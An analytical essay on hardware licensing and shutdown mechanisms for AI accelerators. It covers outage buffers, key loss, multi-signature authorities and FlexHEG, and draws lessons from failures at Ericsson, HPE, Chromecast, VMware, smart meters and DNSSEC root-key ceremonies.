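Losing every copy of the signing key would be much worse for data centers than having it stolen because, as Petrie acknowledges, the loss would permanently disable the chips. Nobody could work out the private key from the public key in the circuit, because a scheme that allowed this would let smugglers do it too. In the firmware version, the maker could recover by installing a new public key, if halted chips still accepted updates.

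Protecting a key against theft can make losing it more likely. Many hardware security modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, so a saboteur who only wants to destroy a key may not need to defeat the module. Each backup copy makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Data centers would want many copies, while an official worried mainly about smuggling would want few.

License renewals could also stop while the key is intact. A government could order the authority to stop issuing licenses, or criminals could encrypt its servers and demand a ransom. If a private company ran the service and went bankrupt, its creditors would have leverage over every data center that needed a renewal. A public licensing office could also lose its funding. The US government shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than a 30-day license. To keep renewing licenses during a shutdown,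 the office would need an automatic system or a law that let its staff keep working.

Petrie would have a regulator approve the licenses, because chip makers have a conflict of interest, and let the makers distribute them from their existing servers. The regulator would not have to run a large online service, but a breakdown at either organization would stop the supply of licenses.

### How long an outage has to last

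The effect of any of these breakdowns depends on how much running time the chips have left. Suppose each license lasts $L$ days and a chip renews when $m$ days remain, which resets its remaining time to $L$ days. A working chip then always has between $m$ and $L$ days left. If the authority staggers the renewals evenly, the chips' remaining times are spread evenly across that range.

Now suppose that the authority goes silent for $T$ days. A chip stops once $T$ exceeds the time it had left when the outage began. No chip had less than $m$ days left, so nothing stops before then. After that, the share of chips that have stopped is

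$$S(T) = \frac{T-m}{L-m} \quad \text{for } m \le T \le L$$

and at $L$ days it reaches 100%.

If chips renew a 30-day license when 10 days remain, and their renewal dates are evenly spread, a 3-day outage that blocks renewals stops none of them. A 15-day outage stops $(15-10)/(30-10)$, or 25%, and a 25-day outage stops 75%. If chips instead renew a 2-day license when 1 day remains, a 36-hour outage stops half.

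If all the licenses renew on one date, every chip has the same time left and they all stop together. In the 30-day example, the chips stop on day 10 if the outage starts just before the renewal date and on day 30 if it starts just after. Staggering the renewal dates makes the shutdown gradual, but doesn't delay the earliest day it can begin. After day 10, 5% of the chips stop each day, so a data center that has lost its first few servers has time to move important work to servers that are still running.

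A long outage can undo the staggering. In the 30-day example, a 10-day outage stops no chips, but half of them come due for renewal while it lasts. If those chips renew on the day the authority returns, half the fleet will share a renewal date from then on, and a badly timed second outage could stop that half at once. The authority could prevent this by giving the waiting chips licenses of different lengths.

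The licensing authority would also need spare capacity. If it could sign licenses only twice as fast as usual, it would take another 10 days to clear the backlog, because new requests would keep arriving in the meantime. It should start with the chips that have the least time left on their licenses.

These figures treat a license as a number of days, but Petrie's embedded design counts the work a chip does. An operator whose chips each had enough allowance for 10 days of work could run half of them for 10 days and then the other half, keeping its most important services going for 20 days. The idle chips would have to stay powered on, since switching them off would erase their allowance.

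### The buffer also slows the switch

Refusing to renew a chip's license has the same effect on the chip as an outage. If the authority turns down a smuggler's renewal request, the smuggler's chip runs for another $m$ days. If the authority decides before the request arrives, the chip still runs until its current license expires, which takes an average of $(L+m)/2$ days across a staggered fleet. The same formula therefore describes how quickly a government could deliberately halt every chip.

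| License length | Renewed with | Stopped by a 36-hour outage | By 5 days | By 15 days | By 25 days | Average running time after a decision to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day left | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 days |
| 7 days | 3 days left | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 5 days |
| 30 days | 10 days left | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 20 days |
| 90 days | 60 days left | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75 days |

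The long licenses look good enough to deter smuggling. If a chip would otherwise work for five years, 75 days of use is about 4% of its working life, and few buyers would pay much for a smuggled chip that lasts only that long. An authority that only wanted to make stolen chips worthless could therefore use 90-day licenses and withstand an outage of up to two months.

An emergency halt needs short licenses. Even the 2-day license takes a full day to stop the first chip and two days to stop the last, and that speed would require every data center to depend on a service that could never be down for much more than a day. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of a license as an open research question and note that smaller licenses need more frequent renewals. The best size depends mostly on which of the two purposes the license is meant to serve, and a single length can't serve both well.

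Owners can save spare licenses to keep their chips running longer after the authority stops renewing licenses. In the firmware version, Petrie suggests storing several on the chip so that renewals don't interrupt work. Both honest operators and smugglers could use saved licenses to keep running after a cutoff.

The buffer does give data centers time to respond, which a stop command would not. Most of the modems disabled in the Viasat attack went down in about 45 minutes. To stop chips on 30-day licenses, attackers would have to keep the authority offline for more than 10 days while its engineers rebuilt the service and every affected government looked for the cause. If the authority were coerced into withholding renewals, a court would also have time to step in. Microsoft restored Nayara Energy's accounts within days of the refiner going to court, and chips on a 30-day license would have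 kept running through a gap of that length.

### Restarting during an outage

The formula assumes that the chips stay on. In the embedded design, a power cut erases any remaining allowance, and each block then generates a new random number that needs a new license. Nobody can prepare that license in advance because the number doesn't exist until the chip starts. A site that loses power during a license outage therefore stays down until the authority can issue licenses again, even if it renewed every license the day before.

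A server restart and a loss of contact with the licensing authority might not be independent failures. A hurricane or a war could cut a region's power and its network connections together. An attacker who had taken the authority offline could also restart servers through their management controllers, turning a brief disruption at one data center into a long shutdown.

Routine maintenance could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Google Cloud's *Known issues* warns of firmware faults in Nvidia's B200 that can interrupt work on machines running for more than 65 days, and the remedy is to reset the GPUs. Petrie doesn't say whether a reset would clear the allowance as a power cut does. If it did, and an operator reset every GPU once in 65 days, about 5% of them would lose their allowance during a 3-day license outage, unless the operator postponed the resets.

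Recovering from other failures would also depend on the authority. Fixing the CrowdStrike crash meant restarting millions of computers. If a bad driver forced a site to restart 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each, the site would need a billion new signatures. An authority built for the earlier example of a million chips renewing twice a day would need about 72 minutes at full capacity to sign for that one site, and a bad driver would probably hit many sites.

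VMware, whose software lets one server run many virtual machines, had a failure of this kind in August 2008 because its developers had left an expiry date in a release meant for customers. Virtual machines on the affected servers began failing to start on August 12, according to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008). Campus Technology's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008) quotes the chief executive explaining that the product license expired when a server's clock reached midnight.

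Accounts differ on what happened to machines that were already running. eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) cites a report that they worked normally and that only starting, resuming or moving a machine failed. A later eWeek article, *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems*, says they shut down at midnight. The first account is more likely because it matches the symptoms in VMware's own notice. Customers who left their machines running were probably unaffected, while anyone who had switched a machine off overnight could not restart it.

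VMware released a temporary patch by the next day and a full fix on August 14. Until then, customers could get around the problem by setting the server's clock back to a date before August 12, though VMware warned that this could break databases and mail servers. A smuggler could use the same trick against any license that relied on the owner's clock, which is a good reason for Petrie to count work instead of dates. VMware's notice also said there was no "licensing backdoor" that it could quickly release a patch to open. People locked out of working equipment will want an emergency override, but smugglers will want one too.

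Letting chips run briefly without a license after power-on would solve the restart problem for honest users. Nvidia does something similar with its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a physical GPU. According to Nvidia, a virtual machine starts at full capability. If it hasn't obtained a license after 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, slow down, and after 24 hours CUDA stops.

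Letting chips run without a license for 24 hours after each start would be far too lenient for a governance switch, because a smuggler could restart them every day. If a restart took 10 minutes, the chips would still be available more than 99% of the time, and little work would be lost because training runs regularly save their progress. A chip could instead use electronic fuses to count how often it had started without a license. With a limit of 20 such starts of 3 days each, a smuggler would get 60 days of computing in total, and a data center could still survive a power cut during a licensing outage. Nobody appears to have proposed this in detail, and it would need a few secure fuses that the chip couldn't reuse.

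The firmware version handles restarts better in one respect, because a chip with spare licenses in its own memory can use the next one when it comes back on and loses only what remained of the license it was using. The variant where the chip sends the regulator a fresh request at every start lacks this advantage.

### Sites with no outside connection

Some data centers keep their machines off every outside network, either because they handle military secrets or to stop thieves from copying an AI model. O'Gara and colleagues say many leading AI developers want to improve their security through measures like this. Staff can carry licenses in on a storage drive, but the trouble this causes depends on the design.

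In the firmware version, staff would send the regulator a list of their chips' device numbers once, by email or through a website. After that, the site would receive licenses but would not need to send out any data from the chips unless the regulator also wanted proof that the old licenses had been used.

The embedded design needs data to travel in both directions at every renewal. Petrie estimates that the random numbers come to about 10 kilobytes (kB) and acknowledges that isolated sites may worry about secrets leaking out with them. His estimate matches a chip with about 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 16 bytes for each random number, a chip would send out 160 kB, and a site with 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes at every renewal. That fits easily on one drive, but nobody at the site could check it for secrets, because encrypted data can't be told apart from random numbers. A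 chip with a hidden flaw could therefore leak data through the one channel that its owner had to leave open.

Petrie describes another type of block that might avoid this, although he proposes it for a different reason. The block combines its serial number with a count of the licenses it has used, instead of using a random number. Staff could predict every number before it left the building and refuse anything unexpected. They could also request the next few licenses early and keep them in a safe in case of a power cut.

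However, the block must burn a fuse each time it uses a license. Petrie calculates that 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licenses over five years. Daily renewal alone would use 1,825, and each restart between renewals would use another, so a chip that restarted every week would run out early. If licenses renewed automatically, an intruder who made a server restart every 10 minutes could use up a new chip's fuses in two weeks and permanently disable the chip. The authority could prevent this by limiting how many licenses a chip receives in a day.

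An isolated site with the random-number design would also lose computing time after every power cut, even with the authority working normally, because staff would have to carry the requests out, have them signed and bring the licenses back. If that took two days, a site with four power cuts a year would lose about 2% of its computing. A government could avoid the delay by giving a trusted military site its own signing key. It couldn't do this in a country it suspected of smuggling, because whoever held the key could license smuggled chips.

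### Devices that failed on schedule

If an expiry date or counter is already inside the equipment, delaying a suspect update or disconnecting the equipment from the network does not help.

On December 6, 2018, at 04:30, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services because a security certificate had expired in software from Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment. A certificate is a signed statement that a key can be trusted, usually until a set date. Ericsson had written this one into the code of the software that manages customers' data connections, and the software failed when that date passed. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), the British regulator Ofcom's report on its investigation, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as those of other brands that use its network.

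O2's staff were managing the incident within 20 minutes, but it took about 12 hours to find a fix that worked. They then brought services back in stages, because reconnecting everyone at once could have overloaded the network.

The same fault hit other operators that day. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) confirmed that customers in several countries were using the two faulty software versions, and Tech Monitor (2018) put the number of countries at an estimated 11. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that SoftBank in Japan was among the affected operators, and that the failure also disrupted London's transport timetables and some hospital trusts. These operators ran separate networks with no common controller, but all had installed software with the same expiry date in it.

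Ofcom found that O2 had not broken its obligations. Ericsson had never told O2 that the certificate was in the code, and O2's acceptance tests, which Ofcom considered robust, weren't designed to find this kind of error. Data centers using a chip maker's closed licensing system would be in the same position. A two-day grace period after the certificate expired, with an alarm, would probably have given O2 and Ericsson time to fix the problem before any customer noticed.

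In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation (3 years, 270 days and 8 hours) unless customers updated the firmware. That number is $2^{15}$, one more than the largest value a signed 16-bit counter can hold, so the drives' hour counter probably overflowed. HPE said that neither the drives nor their data could be recovered after the failure, and that drives put into service together would probably fail at nearly the same time.

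Storage systems spread data across several drives so that they can survive losing one or two, but this doesn't protect against losing all of them in one afternoon. A supplier had told HPE about the first defect in time for customers to act, and HPE offered tools to find the affected drives. In March 2020 HPE issued a second warning, about drives that would fail at 40,000 hours, or a little over four and a half years. StorageNewsletter's *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020) reprints that warning, which describes the second fault as unrelated to the first.

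A licensing scheme for accelerators could contain a hidden limit on how many licenses each chip can use. In the firmware version, a chip with 100 spare fuses could use only 100. If the authority switched to weekly licenses during a crisis and never switched back, every such chip would stop working permanently in under two years. An AI data center that had installed all its accelerators in one month would lose them all at about the same time.

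The Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television, failed in March 2025. Google had issued a ten-year certificate when it launched the second-generation model, and Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) reports that nobody renewed it before it expired on March 9. Phones and other equipment then treated the devices as untrusted. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week’s outage?* (2025) reports that Google used the expired certificate, one of its own, to authenticate the devices, and that the repair moved them to a new one.

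Many owners reset their devices to factory settings, which made things worse because a reset device could not be set up again. Google (2025) told owners not to reset their devices, started sending out a firmware fix on March 13 and announced on March 17 that it had solved the problem. Owners who had already reset theirs needed a new version of the phone app, which reached everyone on March 20, 11 days after the certificate expired. The devices could be repaired remotely because their update system still worked after the certificate expired. An accelerator would likewise need to be able to receive firmware that repairs its licensing even when it has no license.

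These cases give a rough idea of how long the buffer should be. If a license service had been down for as long as O2's network, chips with 2-day licenses would have kept running with about an hour to spare. In an outage of 8 days, the time Google took to repair most Chromecasts, all the chips on the 2-day and 7-day licenses in the table would have stopped, while those on 30-day licenses would have kept running. An 11-day outage would also have stopped 5% of the chips on 30-day licenses. Google and Ericsson are large companies with skilled engineers, so a new government office should probably not count on making repairs faster.

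### A trial that withholds licenses

The shutdown formula is easy to test, because an authority only has to stop issuing licenses to a fleet whose operator agreed to the experiment. The chipmaker would have to supply the firmware.

Suppose several operators lend 1,000 accelerators with 7-day licenses that renew with 3 days left. The authority then stops renewing them on a date the operators don't know. According to the formula, no chip should stop in the first 3 days, half should have stopped after 5 days and all after 7. A second group of 1,000 chips would keep receiving licenses, so that the engineers could subtract ordinary hardware failures. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, borrowing both groups for two weeks would cost about $1.3 million.

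The trial should also include the situations that the formula leaves out:

- Operators cut the power to some chips on the first day and record which ones come back.
- Engineers destroy the working copy of a test key and time how long the authority takes to resume from its backups.
- One of the sites has no outside connection and carries its licenses by hand.
- When service returns, all the waiting chips ask for licenses at once.
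- Engineers move the clocks forward by ten years and set each counter close to its maximum.

The clock and counter tests need only a few chips, because a fault that every chip shares will show up on any of them. These tests would have been the least expensive way to catch the Ericsson and Chromecast failures. Faults that affect a small share of chips are harder to find. Even if none of the 1,000 chips stopped early, the true rate of early stops could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 chips in a fleet of 10 million.

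Companies that use Nvidia's virtual-GPU software could run a small version of this test today, because the software already depends on a license server. By default, a license that a machine fails to return becomes available again after seven days (NVIDIA, 2025). A company could disconnect its license server for a week, restart some of its machines each day and compare the results with Nvidia's documentation. This would show how many services rely on a license that staff had forgotten, though it would not test the security of a chip-level switch.

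Supporters of licensing should want the full trial before any law requires the mechanism. If chips stopped before the third day, or if operators couldn't bring restarted chips back without the authority, they would know that the buffer didn't protect them and how far it fell short. Success with one firmware release would be weak evidence about the next, because VMware's expiry date arrived in an ordinary update. The authority would need to repeat the trial after every major release, and eventually run it on a small share of chips doing real work.

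## Whether limits on speed and scope can contain an attack or a mistake

Long licenses give operators time to react when an authority fails, but they don't limit how many chips the failure eventually affects. Electricity suppliers faced a similar problem with household meters more than fifteen years ago, and most of the remedies engineers proposed then could apply to AI chips.

### The off-switch in electricity meters

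By 2010, governments in Europe and the United States were promoting smart meters, which a supplier can read and control remotely. Many had an off switch, mainly so that suppliers could move customers who hadn't paid onto prepayment without a court order and a home visit. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria imagined a country that runs tens of millions of these meters from one control center. An attacker takes over the center, tells every meter to cut the power, and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so the suppliers can't turn the power back on. Electricians have to bypass the meters house by house, and replacing them takes years.

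The attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, a militant environmentalist or a blackmailer, and a software error could have much the same effect. Anderson and Fuloria discussed four main remedies:

- **Shared control.** If attackers steal one supplier's key, two other parties acting together, such as another supplier and the regulator, can take over its meters.
- **Backup keys.** Each meter also accepts a second key, whose secret half stays offline in a vault until the first is compromised.
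- **Rate limits.** The regulator's signing equipment normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day.
- **Local override.** A customer can press a button for a limited extra supply, perhaps 20 kilowatt-hours.

They also suggested that a meter wait about 14 days before switching a customer to prepayment, so that an attack using that feature would become obvious before anyone lost power.

The remedies can create new risks. If one supplier could use its key to rescue another's customers, a thief who stole that key could seize those customers' meters, so Anderson and Fuloria wanted any rescue to require two parties to cooperate. They also rejected a general emergency "on" switch, because people stealing electricity would use it too.

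Britain adopted versions of several of these ideas. It routes messages between suppliers and meters through a central company, the DCC, whose system is therefore an obvious target. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* quoted a critic, Nick Hunn, who warned that a programmer at a metering company could insert code to turn off every meter a year later. The government brought in GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help add layers of protection against simultaneous disconnection.

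A British meter obeys a remote disconnection command only if the supplier has signed it and the Data Communications Company (DCC) has added its own authentication code. The UK government's *Smart Energy Code Stage 4* (2014), a draft of the system's rulebook, gave the DCC and its users duties over "anomaly detection thresholds". If a supplier sends more commands than its threshold allows, the DCC holds them until the supplier confirms them. According to the Smart Energy Code Company, independent laboratories must also test meters before the meters can join the network.

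No one has publicly reported an attack that disconnected British meters on a large scale. That could mean the safeguards work, or only that no capable attacker has tried.

### Requiring several signatures

Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the license-signing key for AI chips. Suppose there are seven parties and any three can sign. An attacker then needs three of them to forge a license, and renewals stop only if five refuse. With seven parties, these two numbers always add up to eight, so raising the signing threshold makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

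The number of signatures required should depend on what the parties are signing. A blocked renewal is a greater danger to lawful data centers than a forged license, so they are safer if any two of the seven parties can renew. For firmware, it makes sense to require five of the seven, because a bad release can break chips, whereas a missing one usually leaves them running on the old version.

*Resourced Authority* treats custody of the signing key as a basic trust assumption, because whoever holds the key is the governing authority. Sharing custody among seven governments would therefore make them joint governors of every buyer's chips. This would reassure a buyer who fears one of them, but not one who fears that they might act together.

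### Separate keys for separate batches

Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key to contain a theft, which would also contain the loss of a key. Suppose a fleet of 10 million chips is split into 20 equal batches, and the authority has a 0.1% chance a year of permanently losing each key.

| | One key | Twenty keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one key in a year | 0.1% | About 2% |
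| Chips that one lost key would disable | 10 million | 500,000 (5%) |
| Average number of chips disabled per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The batches don't reduce the average loss, but they make it very unlikely that key losses alone will stop the whole fleet at once. This works only if the keys are unlikely to be lost together. If the authority kept all 20 keys in the same two safes, one fire at each site could destroy them all. Separate backup sites reduce that risk, but each needs its own guards.

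A flaw in the chips' shared design would still affect all 10 million, and so would an outage at a service that issued licenses for every batch. Splitting the keys would not make either failure less likely. Separate services running different software would help with outages, but a design flaw is harder to contain because that would take chips with different designs. Anderson and Fuloria thought that variety among Britain's meters might limit errors and attacks in this way, since three main meter makers and six suppliers allowed up to 18 combinations.

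Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of security block on each chip doesn't provide this protection. If a chip runs only when all its blocks work, a fault in any one kind can stop it, so the mixture gives lawful owners more ways to lose the use of their chips.

Batches also need to be spread across data centers. A company that bought all its accelerators in one month might get them all from one batch, and one lost key would stop the whole site. If the maker mixed batches at random, losing one key would stop only 5% of the chips, but about a third of the servers with eight accelerators would lose at least one ($1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$). Filling each server from one batch and giving each site servers from many batches would be better, because a lost key would then stop only about 5% of the site's servers. The maker would have to track batches through every sale and repair.

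In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the circuit, so each new key would require changing at least one of the masks used to print the chip. Twenty batches would also mean 20 keys to back up and guard.

### A daily limit on shutdowns

A daily cap on how many chips the authority can stop would do the most to limit an attack that uses stop commands. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 chips into China in two years, or roughly 600 a day, so a cap of 1,000 a day would be enough to stop chips smuggled at that rate. Under that cap, an attacker who controlled the system for a week could stop 7,000 chips, which could ruin a small company but would be less than 0.1% of a fleet of 10 million. A second cap for each owner would protect small companies better.

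The same cap would make an emergency halt useless, because stopping 10 million chips at 1,000 a day would take about 27 years. Supporters of an emergency switch would need a way to lift the cap, perhaps with signatures from more parties, and attackers would then target that override. The cap would still protect against a careless clerk or one corrupt official.

Shutdowns are harder to cap when chips run on expiring licenses, because a chip stops when its license isn't renewed, so there are no stop commands to count. The authority could renew every license automatically unless the chip was on a refusal list, and its signing equipment could limit how many chips are added to the list each day. This would stop an intruder from adding a million chips overnight, but it wouldn't prevent shutdowns if the whole service went down. A cap could cover every shutdown only if chips kept running until they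 received an explicit refusal, which a smuggler could block as easily as a stop command.

A cap also works only if all commands pass through the point that enforces it. In October 2026, attackers put refrigeration units in hundreds of French supermarkets into defrost mode, which spoiled food. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted that many of the suspected units connect directly to the internet. A limit enforced at a central office cannot stop attackers who can reach each machine directly. Accelerators have the same weakness if intruders can reach their servers' management controllers.

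### Staged updates and a protected copy

A maker can also release firmware in stages. It might send a release to 1% of chips, wait two weeks, extend it to 10%, and send it to the rest two weeks later. CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage because it went to all its customers at once. To enforce the stages, the maker could include a range of serial numbers in each signed release, so that chips outside the range would reject it. That would limit a mistake, but someone who stole the signing key could sign a release for every chip. Requiring new signatures from several parties at each stage would make such an attack harder.

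Under that staging schedule, 90% of chips would wait four weeks for a security fix, and attackers could meanwhile compare the old and new firmware to learn what the fix repairs. Staging also wouldn't catch the delayed code that Hunn feared.

A protected spare copy of the firmware limits the damage after a bad release has arrived. The NIST guidelines, Special Publication 800-193, describe a small, trusted piece of code that checks the firmware and restores a good copy if the check fails. The main firmware can't overwrite that copy without authorization. This works well against corruption, but a faulty release from the maker would pass a check that detects only tampering. The chip would also need a timer that restored the old version if the new one did not report within, say, ten minutes that it was working. The maker would have to wait until the new release had run safely for some weeks before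 updating the spare copy.

The spare copy also conflicts with rollback protection, because an owner who could deliberately make the new release fail could force the chip back to an old one with a known hole in its license check. A maker would have to choose between retiring old copies quickly, which weakens recovery, and keeping them, which helps smugglers. A spare copy also could not repair a chip if a bad command had already burned its fuses.

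### FlexHEG and the power to change rules

The most detailed proposal for sharing control of the rules is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor. This processor would check everything going in and out, and could block the accelerator if it broke a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It would accept new rules only if $k$ out of $n$ authorized parties had signed them.

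*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a version in which every approver in a small group of major states or blocs must sign new rules. This gives each approver a veto, which prevents any one of them from using the rules for its own political ends. But new rules would come slowly, and only when the approver most willing to accept risk agreed they were necessary. Adding more approvers would make both problems worse.

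Petrie and colleagues also propose that chips stop if they go too long, perhaps three months, without an approved update or a signed confirmation that nothing has changed. If every approver had to sign those confirmations as well, a single government could halt the whole fleet within three months by refusing. To prevent this, they would let any owner return permanently to a baseline set of rules, perhaps only a limit on how many accelerators can work together.

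The baseline would act as a local override, and it is the strongest protection here against all the signers failing at once. If the authority disappeared, data centers could keep running, though in smaller groups. However, smugglers could use the baseline too. Governments could still limit the largest training runs, but no one could order a complete halt.

Attackers who controlled enough signers to approve a single update could do lasting damage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an update can change how chips accept later updates, so the attackers could remove all the other signers from the list. The paper also notes that it is easy to prove that someone signed an update, but proving that nobody secretly signed another would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

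FlexHEG also adds a way to destroy chips. If the sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, the accelerator disables itself permanently, for example by burning a large number of tiny fuses. If one enclosure per thousand had a false alarm each year, a fleet of 10 million would lose 10,000 accelerators annually. A battery would keep the sensors running when the main power was off, but losing battery power too would also make the accelerator disable itself, so chips left unplugged for too long could be destroyed. Petrie and colleagues say an attacker must not be able to trigger the sensors at scale, but they leave the details to future work. They also list a faulty update and a stolen or deleted key among their open research questions.

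Nobody has yet shown that all this works together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the second processor a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, but the demonstration wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements.

### The internet's root-key ceremonies

DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, has had a shared signing authority operating in public since 2010. Its security layer, DNSSEC, uses digital signatures to prove that answers are genuine, and those signatures depend on one master key, the root key. If the signatures made with the root key expired, computers that check them would start rejecting answers. The organization that holds the key must therefore keep signing, just as an authority that licenses chips would have to.

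That organization is ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names. It keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Four times a year, staff and volunteers from around the world meet for a scripted ceremony, which ICANN streams online. Each site has seven volunteers with credentials, and at least three must normally take part before anyone can use the key.

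The ceremony signs only the working keys that another organization, Verisign, uses each day to sign DNS records. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that each quarter has nine slots of about ten days, and the signatures for neighboring slots overlap by at least five days. A chip authority could likewise use its heavily guarded master key a few times a year and sign the billions of licenses with a working key. But the blocks in Petrie's main design have no clock, so they couldn't tell when a stolen working key had expired.

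The root-key system had its first serious delay in February 2020. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how staff in El Segundo tried to open a safe the day before a ceremony and found that the bolt wouldn't retract. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. Its signatures covered April to June, so ICANN still had about six weeks to spare. If a chip authority couldn't issue licenses for four days, every chip on a 2-day license would stop, and so would a quarter of those on 7-day licenses that renew with three days left.

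The April 2020 ceremony was harder because the pandemic kept the volunteers from traveling. ICANN had chosen people in different countries to make collusion difficult, and Davies called that dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat. Four of the seven volunteers sent their credentials to ICANN staff in the Los Angeles area, and ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says only seven people would be in the room. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three so they wouldn't need another ceremony that year.

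The system kept working, but ICANN had to relax its safeguards by letting its own staff hold enough credentials to use the key, although the volunteers watched by video and could object. ICANN could sign nine months ahead because it knew in advance which keys it would need to sign. Petrie's main design uses random numbers that make signing ahead impossible. In the firmware version, an authority could stockpile licenses, but a thief who stole nine months' worth could keep chips running for that long, leaving the switch of little use in the meantime.

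Davies also listed leaving the DNS root unsigned as a last resort. If the ceremonies had failed, DNS operators could have restored service themselves by turning off signature checking on their own machines, whereas owners of licensed accelerators would not be able to turn off the license check on their chips.

Changing the root key has been slow. ICANN postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because many operators weren't ready. For the second change, it abandoned a key made in 2023 because its security modules were nearing the end of their life, according to a timeline from NOG.fi. ICANN published the replacement in January 2025 and began using it on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems.

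Before ICANN changed the root key for DNS, it said that more than 95% of the DNS servers reporting to it had adopted the new key. That was enough for DNS, but if 5% of a fleet of 10 million accelerators missed a change of license key, 500,000 would halt.

DNS has one safeguard that would suit FlexHEG. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the standard for automatic updates, which requires a server to see a new root key, signed by the old one, for at least 30 days before trusting it. An attacker would therefore have to keep control for at least that long. A similar wait before chips accepted a new list of signers would give the other parties time to notice a takeover and stop it. It would also delay the legitimate replacement of a stolen key by a month, unless the chips already trusted a spare. Davies suggested a standby key for DNS, but said it would have to be stored separately so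 that one disaster couldn't destroy both.

The ceremonies are good evidence that several parties can run a signing authority for years and recover from accidents. They are weaker evidence that such an authority could resist coercion, because few governments have much reason to stop the root key from signing, whereas the power to stop a rival's AI chips would be very valuable. Both DNS sites are also in the United States. In 2020, João Luis Silva Damas wrote that people had long worried the country might close its borders during a war or unrest, which would keep foreign volunteers away.

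### Testing both sides of each safeguard

Anderson and Fuloria wanted makers to publish their designs and test plans, and regulators to demand a safety case covering every way an attacker might cut off service. Accelerator makers could do the same before they built a shutdown switch. Publication would show, for instance, whether the 20 batches had separate keys or all relied on one service.

Two independent teams could then attack a working version. The first would get the access that a single compromised party would have, such as one signer's key or an administrator's account at the license service, and a week to stop as many test chips as it could. If the designers claimed that no single compromise could stop more than 5% of the fleet, stopping 6% would disprove the claim. The second team would try to run chips in its own laboratory without permission, using the spare firmware, the baseline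 rules or any other local override. A safeguard that defeated only the first team would have moved the risk from data centers to export controls, and one that defeated only the second would have done the reverse.

Recovery drills would test the people as well as the chips. In 2020 ICANN's facilities allowed for an emergency ceremony without the usual number of volunteers, but Davies said that nobody had clearly defined when to use it. A chip authority could rehearse with three of its seven signers unreachable, one site locked, and another signer refusing on its government's orders. If the remaining three couldn't restore renewals before the test chips' licenses expired, the authority would need longer licenses, a lower signing threshold or more backup sites.
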